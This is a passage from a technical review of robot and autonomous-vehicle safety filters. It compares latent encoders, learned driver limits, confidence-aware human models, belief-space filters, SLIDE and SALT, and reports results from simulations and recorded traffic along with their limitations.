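| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one. Without a filter, the remaining 28% of runs with a reachable goal ended in a contact. With the separate encoder, the ball stopped short in most of those runs instead (22% of the time).

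The team tested whether the latents contained information about the block by making 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first design's filter never distinguished the two scenes, rejecting the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The second design's filter distinguished the scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the third's did so in 86%.

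The first design's filter missed about 2% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block, so this problem was not apparent from its average miss rate. The filter with the separate encoder missed 3% of the hazards caused by the block.

The share of safe actions a filter refuses doesn't always predict how many goals the robot reaches. The exact-state filter refused only slightly fewer safe actions than the first design's filter, but the robot reached almost twice as many goals with it. The refusal rates were measured on random actions, whereas the planner keeps proposing actions that lead toward the goal. A filter that can't detect the block probably refuses many of these actions because the block might be in the way.

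The refusal rates also depend on more than dropped information. The exact state includes everything that determines safety in this maze, yet the classifier refused more safe actions with it than with the separate encoder. That encoder seems to have put the information in a form the small classifier could use more easily.

The advantage of the separate encoder depends on how many misses the engineer allows. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter refused:

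| Allowed miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| World model trained with labels | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

When the designs miss 20% of hazards, they refuse about the same number of safe actions, but few engineers would accept a robot that misses that many hazards. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the design with the separate encoder refuses less than half as many safe actions as the others.

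In the planner test, however, the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes with this design, compared with 1% and 0% with the other two. Part of the reason may be that the other two filters stopped the ball in more than 60% of runs, and a stopped ball can't hit a wall. The 2% target was also based on random actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to the planner's choices. The separate encoder also used a different classifier in this test, which rejected 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

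These results all come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, and the first two designs were each trained only once. They are good evidence that the choice of encoder can matter a lot, but a separate encoder might help another robot less.

### Limits on other drivers learned from traffic

A better encoder doesn't help if the filter is designed for the worst people could do. Reachability analysis normally accounts for anything another driver's car can physically do, including swerving into the next lane without warning. On a highway, the unsafe set then includes states where another car is driving alongside.

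Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, learn narrower limits from recorded driving. They assume that safe drivers always leave themselves a way to avoid a collision, and so obey some barrier condition that limits how fast they approach another car as the gap closes. The method fits this condition as tightly as it can to collision-free recordings. It then solves the reachability game against a driver who makes the worst move that still lets the robot car satisfy the condition.

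With a two-second horizon, the worst-case unsafe set filled 10.9% of the grid of states. The learned limits freed 1.3% of the grid, about an eighth of the unsafe set. They also marked as unsafe 0.15% of the grid that the worst-case analysis had shown to be safe, presumably because the robot car has to satisfy the learned condition too. Two other assumptions, that both cars brake fully or that both keep their speed and direction, each freed slightly more of the grid (about 1.5%) but wrongly marked 2.5–2.8% of it as unsafe.

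The team also applied both sets to recordings from a Los Angeles highway. In the tightest 5% of situations, where a filter is most likely to intervene, the learned and worst-case values were nearly the same. Both sets classified some of the recorded situations as unsafe, although none led to a crash. The gain therefore seems modest in practice, and the team has not yet tested a car that uses the learned set.

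If another driver breaks the learned limits, the guarantee no longer holds. Leung and colleagues suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behaviour. The method learns only from safe driving, so its data may leave out the people most likely to cause a crash.

### Detecting whether a driver will yield

A fixed limit is also the same for every driver the robot meets. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the limits during the encounter. When a robot car merges into a roundabout, an approaching driver may follow, adapting to the robot's plan, or lead, expecting the robot to adapt. For either role, the model gives each of the driver's possible paths a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the path's reward for the driver and β measures how closely the driver fits the model. If one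 path's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, that path is about 7.4 times as probable when β is 20, but only 1% more probable when β is 0.1.

The filter repeats four steps:

1. It compares the last two seconds of driving with both roles and three values of β, and updates the probability of each combination.
2. It predicts the next two seconds and discards any path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
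3. It takes the most extreme acceleration and steering among the remaining paths as the driver's limits.
4. It looks up the unsafe set that the team has computed in advance for those limits.

If the driver fits neither role, low values of β become more probable and all paths look about equally likely. The limits then widen until the filter again guards against the worst case.

The team simulated 20 merges with each of three kinds of driver. The override rate shows how often the safety controller took over. (The paper defines it as a number of time steps but discusses it as a percentage.)

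| Simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case set | Override rate, adaptive set | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Fits it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |

None of these 20 runs ended in a collision, which shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 14%.

This freedom depends on the assumption that the driver will keep behaving as the model predicts, and the confidence estimate is meant to detect drivers who don't. When the team removed the estimate, the robot collided in 25% of runs with the driver who ignored it. The model of mutual influence also mattered. In a version that left out drivers' reactions to the robot, the override rate was 24.7 even with drivers who fitted the full model, because those reactions made them look unpredictable.

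The team then replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. The adaptive set was smaller than the worst-case set and flagged fewer encounters as unsafe, but real drivers still sometimes entered it. A replay can't show how the drivers would have responded to the robot. It also doesn't test a driver who yields for two seconds and then accelerates, which the filter could detect too late.

### Planning for what the robot will learn

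Tian and colleagues' filter updates its limits as the robot learns, but each calculation assumes that the robot will learn nothing more. A belief-space filter also accounts for future learning. For example, it may let a car approach a person at the roadside because the car should be able to detect whether the person is riding a Segway before it is too late to stop.

*Deception Game* (2023) introduced this approach, and Hu developed the safety test for it described earlier. The filter computes V for a combined state z, which contains the physical state x and the robot's belief about the person:

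V(z) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w in W(z) of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the next combined state, which includes the updated belief. W(z) contains only the movements that fit a hypothesis the robot still considers likely enough. In Hu's simulation, a pedestrian can move at up to about 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to about 8 m/s. Once the car has ruled out the Segway, it must allow for about 2 m of movement in the next second instead of about 8 m.

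Hu ran 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to make the car fail. With the belief-space filter, 94.3% of runs were safe and 99.8% were completed within ten seconds. With a filter that considered only the physical state, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. (The completion rates evidently include some unsafe runs, because more runs were completed than were safe.)

The more cautious filter was also less safe, which is surprising. If the filters' values were exact, guarding against more movements should not cause more failures from the states that a filter classifies as safe. But both filters were neural approximations, so approximation error may explain the result. The physical filter may also have classified so few states as safe that its safety policy often had no action to learn that would prevent failure.

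The freedom depends on what Hu calls the inference hypothesis, that the person's actual movement always lies in W(z). The hypothesis failed in 475 of the 20,000 runs in the earlier test. Of those 475 runs, 71% were unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The opponent had learned to exploit the hypothesis by moving in ways that kept the car from determining what kind of person it was facing.

The classifier Hu added to catch such cases rejects about 5% of starting situations. Raising the threshold on V everywhere achieves the same guaranteed safety but rejects far more situations.

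### Counting on people to make way

A robot can save more time if it expects people to react to it. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for mugs and bottles on the same table. Their method, SLIDE, predicts how the person will move in response to the robot's plan and guards only against the likely movements. They tested each method in 1,000 trials:

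| Method | Collided | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Person modelled as an adversary | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 0.7 seconds faster than the worst-case policy. It had 19 collisions, compared with 14 for the worst-case policy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The robot without a safety controller was the slowest of the four, but it also used a different method to reach for objects, so the table doesn't show how much a safety controller slows the robot.

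The assumption is that the person will react like the simulated person in the data behind the predictions, who was programmed to switch from a mug to a bottle, or the reverse, when the robot seemed to be going for the same kind of object. SLIDE performed well with a stubborn person who never switched, colliding in 1.8% of trials. With an adversarial person who always went for the robot's apparent target, the collision rate doubled to 3.8%. The team didn't test the worst-case policy with the adversarial person, so it is unclear how much safer that policy would have been.

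The experiment also had no human participants and didn't measure perceived safety. People may make way for a robot because it frightens them, and the robot would then save time while making them worse off.

### Suggesting a different goal

Sometimes a robot can't complete its task safely. In 41 of the 150 maze episodes, the block cut the ball off from its goal, so even a perfect filter could only have kept the ball from crashing. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) filters the goal instead of the action. If the robot can't safely do what the user asks, it proposes the most similar goal that it can achieve.

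Their method, SALT, treats the goal g as an extra state variable that never changes. It then learns whether the robot's existing policy can reach g without a failure on the way. With signs that match the earlier equations, the value function is

V(s, g) = min{ ℓ_g(s), max{ r_g(s), V(s′, g) } }

where ℓ_g is the failure margin, r_g is positive only at the goal, and s′ is the next state under the policy. V is positive if the robot is at the goal now or will get there later, and doesn't fail first. Before the robot moves, SALT searches for the goal closest to the request for which V is not negative.

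The team tested SALT in simulation with a car driving through a narrow passage and an arm lifting one of three kitchen objects. They compared it with two other ways of predicting failure. One raises an alarm when five copies of the policy disagree about what to do, and the other predicts total reward. The percentages are shares of all runs.

| Method | Car: false alarms | Car: missed failures | Arm: false alarms | Arm: missed failures |
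|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among policies | 12.3% | 19.8% | 32.7% | 5.3% |
| Predicted reward | 4.9% | 35.8% | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| SALT | 1.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% | 12.3% |

SALT was clearly best for the car, with the fewest false alarms and the fewest missed failures. For the arm, the policies that disagreed caused more false alarms but missed fewer failures. The three methods had different miss rates on the arm, so these results don't show which would refuse the fewest safe goals at the same level of safety.

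The robot also has to identify which alternatives the user would accept. The team showed 20 people from university laboratories a table with a red mug, a red bowl and a brown bowl, and asked which objects could replace a requested one for drinking soup or for sorting the kitchen by colour. SALT matched their answers in 70–100% of cases when it measured similarity with GPT-4o or with a model trained on a user's preferences. When the arm couldn't lift the red bowl, a simpler comparison of word meanings matched only 2% of answers for soup and 10% for sorting.

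The 70–100% figure includes cases where the robot could do what the user originally asked, so it overstates how well SALT chooses alternatives. When the request was the red mug for soup, 35% of people wanted neither of the other objects. The preference model learned from a simulated user, and the 20 people never interacted with the robot.

This freedom depends on an accurate V and a user who is willing to change the request. If V is too high, the robot can propose a goal and then fail to reach it. This could happen with the arm, because V wrongly predicted success in 12.6% of test cases near the boundary. In that task, failure meant closing the gripper without the object in it, so the results are more about the arm's competence than about danger to people.
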